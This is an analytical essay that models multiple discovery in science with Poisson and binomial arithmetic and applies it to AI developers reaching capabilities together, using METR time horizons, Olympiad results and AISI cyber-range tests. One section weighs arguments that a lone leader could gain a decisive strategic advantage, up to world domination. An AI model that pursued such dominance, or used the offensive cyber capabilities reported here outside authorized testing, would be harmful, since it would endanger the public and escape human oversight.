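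We can write the argument as four premises and a conclusion:

1. The recorded grades follow a Poisson distribution.
2. Only a large number of independent attempts, each with a small chance of success, would produce that distribution.
3. If each attempt has a small chance of success, the discovery itself is uncertain.
4. If discoveries were inevitable, high grades would be more common than low ones.
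5. Therefore discoveries are uncertain, and chance explains multiples better than the zeitgeist does.

Premise 1 is false for Merton's list, at least with a single λ. Premise 2 is too strong, since four searchers with a fair chance each can produce much the same counts as many searchers. But the argument would fail even if both were true, because premise 3 wrongly equates one person's chance of success with everyone's.

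Simonton's illustration of the Poisson distribution, deaths from horse kicks in the Prussian army, shows the mistake. In the best-known version of the figures, ten army corps lost 122 men in 20 years, or 6.1 a year. Each death was a freak accident, but the chance that all ten corps would go a whole year without one was only about 1 in 450. Similarly, when thousands of people pursue a ripe discovery, each is unlikely to make it but someone very likely will, as with an apple on the tree with 5,000 pickers.

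A good Poisson fit would be evidence that people search independently and that possible discoveries have roughly equal rates. Whether a discovery is inevitable depends on how large λ is and on whether people keep searching until someone succeeds.

Premise 4 is more useful because it is about the size of λ. If λ is the same for every discovery and nobody stops after a first success, each pattern Simonton mentions sets an upper limit on λ.

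| Pattern | λ must be below | Share of possible discoveries made at that λ |
|---|---|---|
| Doublets outnumber triplets | 3 | 95% |
| Doublets outnumber all higher grades together | 1.79 | 83% |
| Singletons outnumber all multiples | 1.26 | 72% |

So counts that fall from doublets onwards are compatible with people making 95 percent of the discoveries within reach. The comparison with singletons is stricter, but it needs a record of singletons. None of the three limits holds if people stop working on a problem when they hear that someone has solved it.

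### Does a poor fit support inevitability?

Li and colleagues draw the opposite conclusion. They reject the Poisson distribution because of its thin tail, and keep Merton's view that discoveries become inevitable. Their conclusion doesn't follow from the counts either.

A long tail may mean that some discoveries are much easier than others. On the tree with 200 low apples and 800 high ones, nearly all the large multiples came from the low branches. The pickers took 95 percent of the low apples but only 39 percent of the high ones. A historian who looked only at the tail would be wrong to conclude that picking any given apple on the tree was nearly inevitable, although this was true of the low ones.

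The tail may also arise because one success encourages others. But a discovery is inevitable only if someone was bound to make it a first time, and encouragement from earlier successes doesn't affect that.

### Simonton's four tests

Simonton's 1979 study used two tests based on grades and two based on eminence. It ranked chance first, zeitgeist second and genius third.

How much that ranking means depends on whether the theories disagree about the results. The table sets out what each seems to imply.

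| Test | Chance | Zeitgeist | Genius |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grades of all multiples | Mostly low | High, or low if news stops the search | Low, because few people are capable |
| Grades within a discipline | Mostly low | Higher in crowded disciplines, unless news stops the search | Low |
| Eminence and number of multiples | Rises with output | Rises with output | Rises more slowly than output, or falls |
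| Eminence and priority | No link | No link | Eminent people come first |

Analyzing disciplines separately is sensible, because pooling fields with different values of λ lengthens the tail, but it also makes the samples small. If the study's 579 multiples were divided evenly among nine disciplines, the number Simonton used in a 1975 study of scientific discovery, each discipline would have about 64. A list of 64 with the same proportions as Merton's would have a chi-square of about 4.7, below the threshold of 5.99, so a model that clearly fails on the full list would pass in every discipline.

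The test that compares scientists' eminence with their participation in multiples has a different weakness. Under a Poisson distribution with a λ of 1, any discovery a person makes has a 63 percent chance of being a multiple, whoever that person is. Someone with 100 discoveries should take part in about 63 multiples, and someone with ten in about six. Eminent scientists tend to have more discoveries, so they should have more multiples even if they have no special gift. Simonton himself notes that more prolific scientists have higher odds of duplicated effort.

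The zeitgeist theory predicts the same relationship. With a λ of 5, the two scientists would take part in about 99 and 10 multiples, respectively. A better measure would be the share of each person's discoveries that somebody else also made. The genius theory implies a lower share for the greatest scientists. For everyone else, the share would help distinguish a λ of 1 from a λ of 5, provided biographers recorded singletons as carefully as multiples.

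Priority is even harder to interpret, because winning it helps make a person eminent, and eminence affects who gets the credit. Merton (1968), in *The Matthew Effect in Science*, drew on Harriet Zuckerman's interviews with Nobel laureates, who repeatedly said that famous scientists receive too much credit and unknown ones too little. Early in his career, one physicist was irritated when a famous man got the credit for something they had both worked out. Later he suspected that he was getting credit for other people's ideas.

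Merton also describes a paper by Lord Rayleigh whose author's name was lost before it reached a committee of the British Association for the Advancement of Science. The committee rejected it as the work of a crank, then found merit in it after learning who had written it. If an unknown scientist had submitted the same result first, historians might never have learned of it, and Rayleigh would have appeared to be the first to discover it.

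The two tests of eminence can therefore count against a simple genius theory, with some allowance for biased records. They do little to separate chance from zeitgeist, because both theories make the same predictions on these tests. Any evidence for chance over zeitgeist has to come mainly from the grades, and a zeitgeist theorist can explain those by saying that people stop searching once they hear of a discovery.

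### How many scientists is a genius worth?

Merton thought the genius and zeitgeist explanations of discovery were compatible. He defined a scientific genius as someone whose discoveries others would eventually have made, though it would have taken a group of scientists to make them all.

Merton's best example was the physicist Lord Kelvin. He found that Kelvin had taken part in at least 32 multiples, and that it took 30 other people to contribute what Kelvin had contributed to them. Merton thought the same pattern held for Galileo, Newton, Faraday, Maxwell, Gauss and most Nobel laureates. The pattern answers the objection that a discovery with two discoverers cannot have required a genius. Kelvin was exceptional because he made so many discoveries, even if other people could have made each of them.

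The example has a built-in bias, however, because every multiple has another discoverer by definition. Kelvin's multiples were therefore bound to show that others could match him, and only his singletons could show the opposite. Merton regarded singletons as discoveries that would have been multiples if somebody had not forestalled them, but Kelvin's list of multiples cannot establish that.

Whether a genius is replaceable also depends on λ. Suppose a field has 100 possible discoveries and a λ of 1.5, and one great scientist contributes 0.3 of that 1.5. That scientist makes about 26 of the discoveries. The others, with a λ of 1.2, would also make about 18 of those and miss about eight. If the others had a λ of 5, they would miss fewer than one. Merton's claim that others would eventually make a genius's discoveries therefore requires a large λ or a long wait.

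Merton thought great scientists had an effect that the many other scientists who together made the same discoveries lacked. He held that others had already arrived at many of Freud's ideas, but that it took Freud to focus psychologists' attention on them. A set of ideas takes shape sooner when one person or group holds most of it than when dozens of people each hold a piece. If so, losing a genius could change the direction of a science even if others still made each of the discoveries.

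### Chance within a zeitgeist

Simonton's later work also combines the theories. *Creativity in Science* makes chance the primary cause and treats logic, genius and zeitgeist as influences that strengthen or constrain it. His 2018 account is more specific about where these influences act.

Simonton supposes that each researcher learns a somewhat different sample of a field's ideas from teachers, books and colleagues. Researchers then combine these ideas without knowing which combinations will work. They discard most of the failures themselves, and other specialists decide which of the remaining results to accept. The zeitgeist therefore influences discovery twice, first by supplying the ideas and later by filtering the results. Which researcher puts the right ideas together is largely a matter of chance.

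*Scientific Creativity* (2021) puts the middle step into a formula. Simonton defines the creativity of an idea as

c = (1 − p) × u × (1 − v)

where p is the initial probability that the scientist comes up with the idea, u is how useful it turns out to be, and v is how much the scientist knew about its usefulness in advance. All three run from 0 to 1. An idea with p = 0.2, u = 0.8 and v = 0.5 scores 0.32. A routine solution scores close to zero, because the scientist thinks of it at once and already knows that it works. Simonton calls a combination "blind" when v is near zero.

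Blindness in this sense describes only one scientist's state of mind, and λ can depend much more on how many other people have the same ideas to combine.

Suppose a discovery requires combining two ideas. In a field of 1,000 researchers, 10 percent know each idea, so about ten people know both if the two groups overlap only by chance. If each of those ten has a 1 percent chance of combining the ideas, λ is 0.1 and the field will probably miss the discovery. Then a popular textbook explains both ideas to everyone. Each researcher who knows both still has a 1 percent chance of combining them, but λ is now 10, and the chance that nobody does is less than 1 in 20,000.

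The researchers still work blindly and chance still decides which of them succeed, but the textbook has made it almost certain that at least one will. Simonton's synthesis is therefore compatible with either reading until somebody estimates λ, and his conclusion that sociocultural determinism is "dead and buried" goes further than his model supports.

He also supports that conclusion by arguing that most multiples are not really the same discovery. Newton's calculus and Leibniz's differed radically, and Simonton thinks Newton's clumsier version held back abstract mathematics in England for more than a century. Similarly, historians can group several steam turbines as one invention, although their designs had little in common.

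The objection matters because λ depends on how broadly we describe a discovery. Suppose there are ten workable designs for a steam turbine, each with a λ of 0.3. Each design has a 26 percent chance of appearing, but the rates add up to 3, so the chance that somebody builds any steam turbine at all is 95 percent. A zeitgeist theorist who says that the turbine was nearly inevitable and a historian who says that a particular design was a lucky accident can both be right.

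### What dates can show

The dates of discoveries provide evidence that is missing from the grades. According to Simonton, one study found that a fifth of multiples occurred within one year, while more than a third took a decade or longer. The average gap between duplicates fell from about 86 years in the sixteenth century to about two in the twentieth. He attributes the fall to faster communication.

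That is plausible, but part of the fall may be due to when the historians were writing. A duplicate of a 1950 discovery that came 86 years later would not appear until 2036. Lists compiled in the twentieth century therefore leave out the longest gaps between recent discoveries and their duplicates. Growth in the number of scientists would also shorten the gaps under either reading.

Long gaps between independent discoveries count against the most rigid form of determinism. Kroeber claimed that the discovery of the laws of heredity was possible only in 1900 and inevitable then. Hugo de Vries, Carl Correns and Erich von Tschermak announced the laws within a few weeks of each other that year, but Mendel had found them 35 years earlier. Simonton asks how Mendel could have been ahead of his time if the times were responsible for the discovery. National differences can't explain the gap either,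 since Tschermak was Austrian, like Mendel, and his grandfather had taught Mendel botany.

Yet a steady chance of success explains the three rediscoveries of 1900 no better than Kroeber's account explains Mendel's earlier discovery. Fast communication would explain why no one else made the discovery independently after 1900, but not why three people made it in quick succession. If discoverers had arrived at a steady rate of one every 35 years, the chance of two more in the two months after de Vries would have been about 1 in 88,000. Kroeber picked this case because it was striking, so the figure overstates the evidence against a steady rate. Still, it is more plausible that λ was low when Mendel succeeded and had risen by 1900, perhaps because more biologists had turned to heredity.

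### Changing the number of searchers

The two readings differ most clearly on what would happen if more people searched. Doubling the number of searchers doubles λ, but the number of discoveries may hardly change.

| λ before doubling | Discoveries made before, per 1,000 possible | Discoveries made after | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 95 | 181 | 90% |
| 1 | 632 | 865 | 37% |
| 5 | 993 | 1,000 | 0.7% |

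Additional researchers mostly duplicate each other's work if discoveries are nearly inevitable, but mostly find new things if chance leaves many discoveries unmade.

Merton's worry about funding bodies suggests an experiment. He reports that people expected the Bio-Sciences Information Exchange, which collected information about research in progress in the United States, to help funders avoid duplication. Suppose funders chose some problems at random to receive one grant and others to receive three. The difference between the two groups in how many problems researchers solved would indicate whether λ was low. Ordinary funding records are less informative because funders may give more grants to problems that already look promising.

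Kroeber's figures for Islamic science allow a rougher comparison. They show no notable scientist between 700 and 750, but at least a dozen in every half-century from 800 to 1050, after the Abbasid caliphs had founded the House of Wisdom in Baghdad. Simonton agrees with Kroeber that such changes happen far too quickly for inherited talent to explain them. The figures suggest that institutions can raise λ a great deal, but they don't show how high it got, since a society can go from making 1 percent of possible discoveries to 30 percent and still miss most of them.

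War also changes the number of people doing research, but its effects on science are inconsistent. In a 1976 study of seven European nations, Simonton found that war encouraged science in the next generation in England and Russia and discouraged it in Spain. He found no significant relationship in Germany or Italy. War disrupts so much else that these results are weak evidence about the effect of the number of researchers alone.

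### Communities cut off from each other

Two isolated communities allow a more direct test, because news from one cannot stop or encourage searchers in the other. If both start with the same knowledge, we can ask what share of one community's discoveries the other also makes.

This could distinguish between two models that the grades cannot. The model with an exponential spread of difficulty and 63 percent nulltons fits Merton's list exactly as well as its counterpart with no nulltons. But the model with nulltons predicts that a second, equally large community searching the same problems for the same time would make only 54 percent of the first community's discoveries. In the model without nulltons, people work on every problem until somebody solves it, so the second community would eventually make them all.

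The overlap also gives an estimate of how many discoveries were possible. Suppose one community makes 300 discoveries, another makes 200, and 60 are the same. The first community has made 30 percent of the second's discoveries. If the second community's discoveries are a fair sample of everything within reach, the first community's 300 are 30 percent of the total, which must be 1,000. Together the communities have made 440, leaving 560 nulltons. Ecologists estimate the number of fish in a lake in the same way, by marking one catch and counting the marked fish in the next.

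Unequal difficulty makes this estimate too low, because both communities tend to make the easy discoveries. Two separate groups of pickers at the tree with low and high apples would each take about 505 of the 1,000 apples and have about 304 in common, so the calculation would give a total of 837. Differences in attention make the estimate too high. If Soviet and American mathematicians chose different problems, they would have few results in common, even if each group could easily have solved the other's problems.

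Nobody seems to have made such a count for the Cold War, and individual cases conflict. Diaconis needed a Soviet colleague's help with a problem that no American he asked could solve, but *Some Comments on Multiple Discovery in Mathematics* lists Cook's theorem, the founding result on NP-completeness, as a simultaneous discovery. Stephen Cook, of the University of Toronto, presented it in 1971, and Leonid Levin independently reached an equivalent result in the Soviet Union. To use such cases as a test, a historian would need to list one side's important results before checking how many the other side had found, because starting from known multiples would guarantee a high overlap.

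Scientists who hid their work offer a smaller version of the test. Cavendish, for example, left many findings unpublished. His papers include these discoveries whether or not anyone else ever made them, so a historian could count how many of them other people made within 20 or 50 years. The count would have to exclude findings that leaked. Chester Moore Hall invented a lens free of colour distortion and kept it secret. Lists of multiples credit John Dollond with inventing it independently three decades later, but according to Simonton, Dollond had learned from Hall's work that such a lens was possible.

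## How many AI developers each reading expects to reach a capability together

Multiple discovery is in one respect easier to study in AI than in the history of science. Only a few companies can build a leading AI model, and we can name most of them, whereas a historian of calculus cannot say how many people tried to invent it. We can therefore ask how many of those companies reached a given capability within, say, six months of the first.

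The Poisson distribution is a poor approximation here, because there may be only five developers and each may have a fair chance.

Suppose n developers pursue the same capability, and each succeeds at a constant rate of h per year, whatever the others do. One developer then waits 1/h years on average. As in Lipton and Regan's model of theorem proving, the chance of success within a window of length L is

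q = 1 − e^(−hL)

When the first developer succeeds, n − 1 are still trying. Because the rate is constant, their past work has brought them no closer, and each has the same chance q of succeeding before the window closes. The number who do so therefore follows the binomial distribution from the apple tree example, with n − 1 developers in place of the pickers and q as each one's chance.

On average, (n − 1)q other developers join the first, and the probability that none do is e^(−(n − 1)hL). Since the calculation starts from a first success, it does not need an estimate of the number of nulltons, the potential discoveries that nobody makes.

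### A slow search and a ripe capability

In an example with five developers and a six-month window, each developer under the chance reading might be trying uncertain ideas and need two years on average, which makes hL 0.25 and q 22 percent. Under the inevitability reading, the shared prerequisites have arrived, perhaps a published method and enough computing power to use it. If each developer then needs only four months on average, hL is 1.5 and q is 78 percent.

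| Others who join within six months | Two-year average wait | Four-month average wait |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 37% | 0.2% |
| 1 | 42% | 3% |
| 2 | 18% | 18% |
| 3 | 3% | 42% |
| 4 | 0.2% | 36% |
| Average number | 0.9 | 3.1 |

The two waits, two years and four months, are illustrative and were not measured. They differ enough that even a handful of capabilities should show which is closer to the truth, provided all capabilities are alike.

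A developer who reaches a capability alone may have found something that others would have found too. In the slow case, the first of the five developers succeeds after about five months on average, and the chance that at least one succeeds within a year is 92 percent. Without the developer who got there first, it would have taken six months on average for one of the other four to succeed. When several capable developers are at work, a capability can be almost certain to appear within a year or two, even if one company reaches it well before the rest.

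### When some capabilities are ripe and others are not

Real capabilities are probably a mix of slow ones, which may need an unusual idea, and ripe ones, which follow almost automatically from larger models. If half are of each kind, an average of two developers join the first. The average would also be two if all capabilities were alike and each remaining developer had a 50 percent chance of joining, which corresponds to an average wait of about nine months.

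| Others who join within six months | Half slow, half ripe | All capabilities alike |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 18.5% | 6% |
| 1 | 23% | 25% |
| 2 | 18% | 38% |
| 3 | 23% | 25% |
| 4 | 18% | 6% |

Someone who knew only that two others join on average might therefore conclude that developers typically need about nine months, although no capability in the mixture has that wait. They would also underestimate by a factor of three how often one developer reaches a capability alone and how often all five reach it together.

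The spread of the counts distinguishes the two readings. Among 20 capabilities, the mixture should produce about seven cases in which either nobody or everybody joins, compared with two or three if all capabilities are alike. The chance of six or more such cases is about 80 percent under the mixture and 3 percent otherwise.

The spread also affects what to expect partway through a window. Suppose three months have passed and the first developer is still alone. If all capabilities are alike, the chance that it stays alone for the remaining three months is 25 percent. In the mixture it is 56 percent, because three months without a rival are strong evidence that the capability is one of the slow ones.

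As with Merton's list, a wide spread does not prove that the capabilities differ in difficulty. It could also arise if news of some successes helps rivals much more than news of others.

### What changes the number who join

Adding developers raises the number expected to reach a capability along with the first only if the newcomers bring their own resources. The November 2026 paper *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, which models competition between AI labs, explicitly assumes that adding a lab leaves each lab's computing power unchanged instead of dividing a fixed industry total. The table compares the two assumptions for the slow case, with each developer's rate of success proportional to its resources.

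| Developers | First is alone if each has its own resources | First is alone if all share a fixed total |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 78% | 54% |
| 5 | 37% | 37% |
| 10 | 11% | 32% |
| 20 | 1% | 30% |

If the total rate is fixed, going from five developers to 20 hardly matters. For the same reason, a long list of competitors can mislead. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) cites a 2020 survey that found 72 research programs on artificial general intelligence (AGI) in 37 countries. But *Leading AI companies*, a dataset from the research institute Epoch AI, attributes the most powerful systems to a handful of companies and labs. Suppose five of the 72 programs would each take two years on average to reach a capability, and the other 67 each have a hundredth of their rate. When one of the five succeeds, its chance of being alone for six months is 31 percent, compared with 37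 percent if the 67 small programs didn't exist.

Computing power, rather than chance, might determine when each developer reaches a capability. If a capability appears once a developer's training run reaches a certain size, the gap between two developers depends on how fast their computing power grows. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic's compute spending grows fourfold a year. If rivals' computing power grew at that rate too, a rival with half as much as the leader would be six months behind, and one with a quarter as much would be a year behind. On this view, only developers with at least half the leader's computing power would arrive inside the six-month window, and they would do so every time. A factor of two is a small gap, so small differences in who has the chips could decide whether a capability counts as a multiple.

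Published methods raise every developer's rate at once, which is usually how a slow capability becomes ripe. News that one developer has succeeded can have a similar effect. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* lists several ways ideas reach labs with less computing power: researchers gossip, change jobs, and reconstruct methods from public information. It also describes "four minute mile" effects, in which one lab's breakthrough convinces others that the goal is achievable, so they put great effort into reaching it. Academics nearly reproduced AlphaFold 2, a system that predicts protein structures, within seven months of its release, with little public information to go on.

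If the news cut rivals' average wait from two years to four months, an average of 3.1 others would join, the same number as if the capability had been ripe from the start. The two cases differ in how long five developers take to produce a first success, which is about five months in the slow case and 24 days in the ripe one. To use this difference, a historian would have to know when the developers began working on the capability, which companies rarely announce.

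Secrecy lowers rivals' rates by depriving them of both the method and the encouragement, but it matters less against a rival that does its own research. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) models a leading country and a follower. In the model, the follower erases the lead faster if it relies little on the diffusion of ideas.

Secrecy also distorts the dates. A company that reaches a capability in January and keeps it internal until July will appear second if a rival announces in March. Counts based on release dates therefore partly measure how long companies wait before releasing a model.

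### When AI speeds up research at one company

All these influences could change if AI systems begin to do much of the research, especially if this happens at one company first. The best public evidence is *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. According to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), a small METR team spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data on released and unreleased models, computing power and staff, and interviewed about 15 employees.

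METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks at roughly twice its earlier rate. Bot Mutiny's detailed summary, *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), gives the baseline as March 2024 to October 2025. METR measured a speedup of 1.9 times, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8, on an index that combines many benchmarks. Other analyses of the data gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the acceleration, and guessed that AI assistance accounted for about 80 percent of it.

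In the model with constant rates, if one of the five developers in the slow case doubles its rate, its chance of being first rises from 20 to 33 percent. But the chance that no other developer follows the first within six months falls from 37 to 31 percent, because the faster developer is more likely to catch up when a rival beats it, while its rivals are no slower than before when it wins.

That result treats each capability as a new race, but a company that stays faster can build up a lead from one capability to the next. Suppose the developers start level and progress steadily, one of them s times as fast as the rest. After t years it has made as much progress as the others will have made after s × t years, so they are (s − 1) × t years behind.

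| Leader's pace relative to rivals | Time until rivals are six months behind |
|---|---|
| 1.1 | 5 years |
| 1.4 | 15 months |
| 1.9 | 7 months |
| 2.9 | 3 months |

METR's range thus runs from a negligible advantage to one that would end joint arrivals within a few months. But METR compared Anthropic with its own past, and the table requires a comparison with its rivals. If Anthropic has doubled its speed while the others have sped up by half, the six-month gap takes 18 months to open. If everyone has doubled their speed, existing gaps shrink. A rival four months behind, the average lag Epoch AI finds for the best open-weight models since January 2026, would need only two months to make the same progress.

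When METR included models from all developers, the estimated acceleration fell to 1.4. That figure does not measure Anthropic's pace relative to its rivals either. According to Bot Mutiny, METR suggested the difference could be because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models.

Outsiders can't check much of this. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying the redactions removed information "that could accelerate other AI developers". Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the public models alone could be read as a single jump followed by progress at the old rate, but the unreleased models rule that out.

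Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the assessment, offers a way to think about how hard it would be for a rival to match the acceleration. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, treats progress as the product of training compute and better methods. If the two had contributed equally and compute kept growing at its old rate, methods would have to improve three times as fast for the overall rate of progress to double. Finding better methods takes both labor and computing power for experiments. In Cotra's simple version, these two inputs matter equally and the pace of discovery rises with the square root of labor, so tripling the pace requires nine times as much labor. After allowing for the growing difficulty of finding new ideas, she estimates that labor would have to increase perhaps tenfold, and she doubts that Anthropic could have achieved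 the same acceleration by hiring any number of people.

So a rival without comparable AI probably could not keep up. But a rival whose AI is only somewhat worse would fall behind more slowly, because the rate of discovery grows with only the square root of labor. If AI multiplied the leader's labor by ten and the rival's by five, the rival would discover methods about 71 percent as fast as the leader, given equal computing power for experiments. A company that leads because of AI assistance therefore needs much better assistance than its rivals, or more computing power as well, to pull away quickly.

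### Arguments for a lone leader

The main term in this debate, **decisive strategic advantage**, comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) quotes the definition as a lead "sufficient to enable [one] to achieve complete world domination". This is far more than being the only developer with a capability for six months, but whether a six-month lead could bring it about depends on how long a lead domination would require. According to a reader's 2020 summary of *Superintelligence*, Bostrom thought that a project that reached strong superintelligence months before any other might have time to stop its competitors.

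The five-developer model shows how much depends on that length.

| Lead required | Chance that the first keeps it, two-year average wait | Chance that the first keeps it, four-month average wait |
|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 85% | 37% |
| 3 months | 61% | 5% |
| 6 months | 37% | 0.2% |
| 1 year | 14% | practically none |
| 2 years | 2% | practically none |

Someone who believes a one-month lead is enough can accept that a capability is ripe, that five companies are close to it and that nearly all of them will have it within half a year, and still expect a lone leader more than a third of the time. Someone who thinks the lead must be two years should hardly ever expect a lone leader, even if progress depends on luck.

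Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argues in *The Free World Must Prevail* that superintelligence will give a decisive economic and military advantage. He finds it plausible that "a lead of mere months could be decisive" (quoted in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI*, 2025), but only if there is a rapid intelligence explosion, in which AI systems improve AI faster and faster. His case depends on how much the leader gains per month, so it does not require rivals to be slow by today's standards.

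*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) considers a milder version, in which fully autonomous AI research speeds up progress tenfold. If only one developer had such a system, its rivals would be six months behind after about 20 days. The assumption that only one developer would have it is the weak point. According to Bot Mutiny, METR found that AI could not yet make highly significant and fully autonomous contributions to the most important parts of model training, so nobody can observe how long the first company to automate its research would be the only one able to do so.

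In *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*, Kokotajlo (2019) argued that one project could gain such an advantage even without an intelligence explosion. He started from the objection that technology usually advances continuously, across many projects that trade and steal ideas, so no single project is likely to out-invent the rest of the world. He replied that if AI made technology advance 10 to 100 times as fast, a lead of 3 to 0.3 years could be worth as much as a lead of decades was to nations in the past. A project could keep such a lead by using everyone else's published ideas and hoarding its own.

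Kokotajlo's argument requires ideas to leak no faster than before, or at least not ten times faster. In the model, the leader's pace must rise while the rivals' rate of catching up stays about the same. That is a strong assumption if the rivals also have AI systems that can help them reconstruct the leader's work. Kokotajlo later withdrew some of his support for the argument. According to a note on the Center on Long-Term Risk's copy of *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*, he concluded that the original argument "made a big mistake".

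### Arguments for several close rivals

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum doubt that a developer would gain complete domination even by clearly reaching AGI first. They grant that AGI might accelerate research, but note that unless the winner had a decisive advantage, the losers could still resist, at least jointly, and might catch up in time. If domination required a lead of a year or two, a lone leader would be unlikely by the table's arithmetic, whichever reading is right.

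*Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) concentrates on how fast leads in AI disappear. It criticizes American policy for assuming that a temporary advantage in speed becomes a permanent strategic position, and cites falling costs as one reason AI spreads quickly. Running a model cost $20 per million tokens (the fragments of text that models process) in November 2022 and $0.07 in October 2024, a 280-fold drop. This drop is good evidence that many people soon get to use an ability, but weaker evidence that rival developers can soon build it, because the leader may have cut the price itself.

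In Astral Codex Ten's *Most Technologies Aren't Races*, Scott Alexander compares AI to ordinary technologies. Thomas Edison perhaps won the electricity race, he argues, but Edison only got rich, and every developed country has electricity today. Alexander applies the comparison only if AI is no more important than electricity, cars or computers. An AI that could speed up the invention of its own successors would not meet that condition.

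Commercial competition lies between these positions. In the model from *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, a lab with a one-year lead over two level rivals has a 55 percent chance of winning the commercial prize, compared with 33 percent if all three are level. The same formula gives about 44 percent for a six-month lead, and a rival that arrives just outside the window would still have a 28 percent chance of winning. But the model has a parameter for how strongly arrival dates matter, and at high values the first lab wins almost every time, even if the others are only weeks behind.

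## How many AI developers have reached the same capability together

The five-developer model predicts how many rivals will pass a threshold within a few months of the first developer. Checking this requires a pass mark set in advance, an outside evaluator and the date each developer passed. Hardly any capability meets all three requirements, but four come close. Each of the last three columns counts all the developers that had passed by that point, including the first.

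| Capability | First to pass | Others | 3 months | 6 months | 12 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gold-medal score on the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad | OpenAI and Google DeepMind, July 2025 | Harmonic, July 2025; DeepSeek, November 2025 | 3 | 4 | at least 4 |
| METR time horizon of two hours | OpenAI, August 2025 | Google DeepMind and Anthropic, November 2025 | 1 | 3 | at least 3 |
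| AISI's earlier cyber range | Anthropic, April 2026 | OpenAI, by September 2026 | at least 1 | at least 2 | too early |
| AISI's Zero Energy cyber range | OpenAI, by December 2026 | no other developer tested | unknown | too early | too early |

METR's time horizon is the length of task that a model completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. A cyber range is a simulated computer network that a model tries to break into. AISI is the UK government's AI Security Institute.

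### How the rules change the counts

OpenAI and Google DeepMind announced their International Mathematical Olympiad results two days apart. Both scored 35 points out of 42, the minimum for gold. The Olympiad's coordinators graded Google DeepMind's answers, while three former medalists graded OpenAI's. Harmonic, a start-up, produced proofs that a computer could check. DeepSeek's model attempted the problems four months later, when solutions were widely available online. The number of developers that reached gold is one if only official grading counts, and four if every announcement is accepted.

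An annual exam also makes developers' achievements look closer together in time than they were. If one company's models became good enough for gold in September 2024 and another's in June 2025, both companies would have had their first chance to show it in July 2025. Google DeepMind missed gold by one point in 2024, so its models may have been good enough months before the 2025 exam.

METR's time horizons don't have this problem, because METR can test a model whenever a company releases one. But they rise gradually, so the choice of threshold matters a great deal. OpenAI's GPT-5 was the first model over two hours, at about 2 hours 17 minutes. Grok 4, from Elon Musk's company xAI, had reached about 1 hour 50 minutes a month earlier. With a threshold of an hour and three quarters, xAI would have been first, OpenAI and Anthropic would have followed within three months, and Google DeepMind would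 have followed within five. The three-month count would rise from one developer to three. METR's uncertainty was much larger than those 15 minutes, since its 95 percent range for GPT-5 ran from about one hour to more than four. (METR has since changed its tasks and revised its estimates.)

The cyber results are clearer and leave little doubt about which models passed. Zero Energy is a hardened company network with no deliberately planted way in. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra broke into it in all 12 of its runs. EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 11 runs before an infrastructure fault stopped the last one, and that the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. A model with a true success rate below 78 percent would succeed in all 12 runs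 less than 5 percent of the time.

It is very uncertain which other developers could have reached the same capability. AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) covers three models, all from OpenAI, which AISI tested with their safeguards disabled. Zero Energy may look like a singleton only because no other developer has had a chance to make it a doublet.

In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to beat the earlier range, a small, weakly defended network. OpenAI's date in that row is an inference. OpenAI was already using GPT-6 Astra in early September, and a model that can break into Zero Energy could presumably have beaten the easier network too. If so, OpenAI was at most about five months behind Anthropic, and may have been much closer.

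### Comparing the counts with the predictions

If the field consists of OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, xAI and Meta, and any developer METR did not record as passing had failed, then two of OpenAI's four rivals reached a two-hour time horizon within six months. The model gives that outcome an 18 percent chance whether each developer needs two years on average, as in the slow search, or four months, as with the ripe capability, so the result does not favor either case over the other.

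A different window or threshold produces evidence where there was none.

| Rule for METR's time horizons | Rivals who joined | Chance with a two-year wait | Chance with a four-month wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 hours, six-month window | 2 of 4 | 18% | 18% |
| 2 hours, three-month window | 0 of 4 | 61% | 5% |
| 1¾ hours, three-month window | 2 of 4 | 6% | 37% |

The middle row favors the slow search by about 12 to 1, and the bottom row favors the ripe capability by about 6 to 1. Nobody had a strong reason to prefer one of these rules over the others before seeing the results.

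The Olympiad is ambiguous in a different way. Anthropic, xAI and Meta announced no gold-medal score that summer, and whether the result favors the two-year wait or the four-month wait depends on how we count them. If we treat them as having failed, one of OpenAI's four rivals joined it, which has a 42 percent chance with the two-year wait and a 3 percent chance with the four-month wait. If we leave them out because they may never have tried, OpenAI had one rival and that rival joined, which has a 22 percent chance with the two-year wait and a 78 percent chance with the four-month wait.

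More rows would help only if they were independent evidence. A single improvement in training can raise a company's scores in mathematics, programming and hacking at once, so ten capabilities that the same new model passes in the same month are closer to one observation than to ten. The spread of the counts could show whether the capabilities are a mixture of slow and ripe ones or are uniform, but the earlier calculation assumed 20 unrelated capabilities. The table has only two with a complete six-month window, and they overlap.

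### How far behind the others are

Measuring the average lag avoids having to choose a threshold. Epoch AI puts this lag at four months for the best open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, which happens to equal the average wait in the ripe example. If the lag varies as the constant-rate model assumes, an open-weight model would match a new capability within three months 53 percent of the time, within six months 78 percent and within a year 95 percent.

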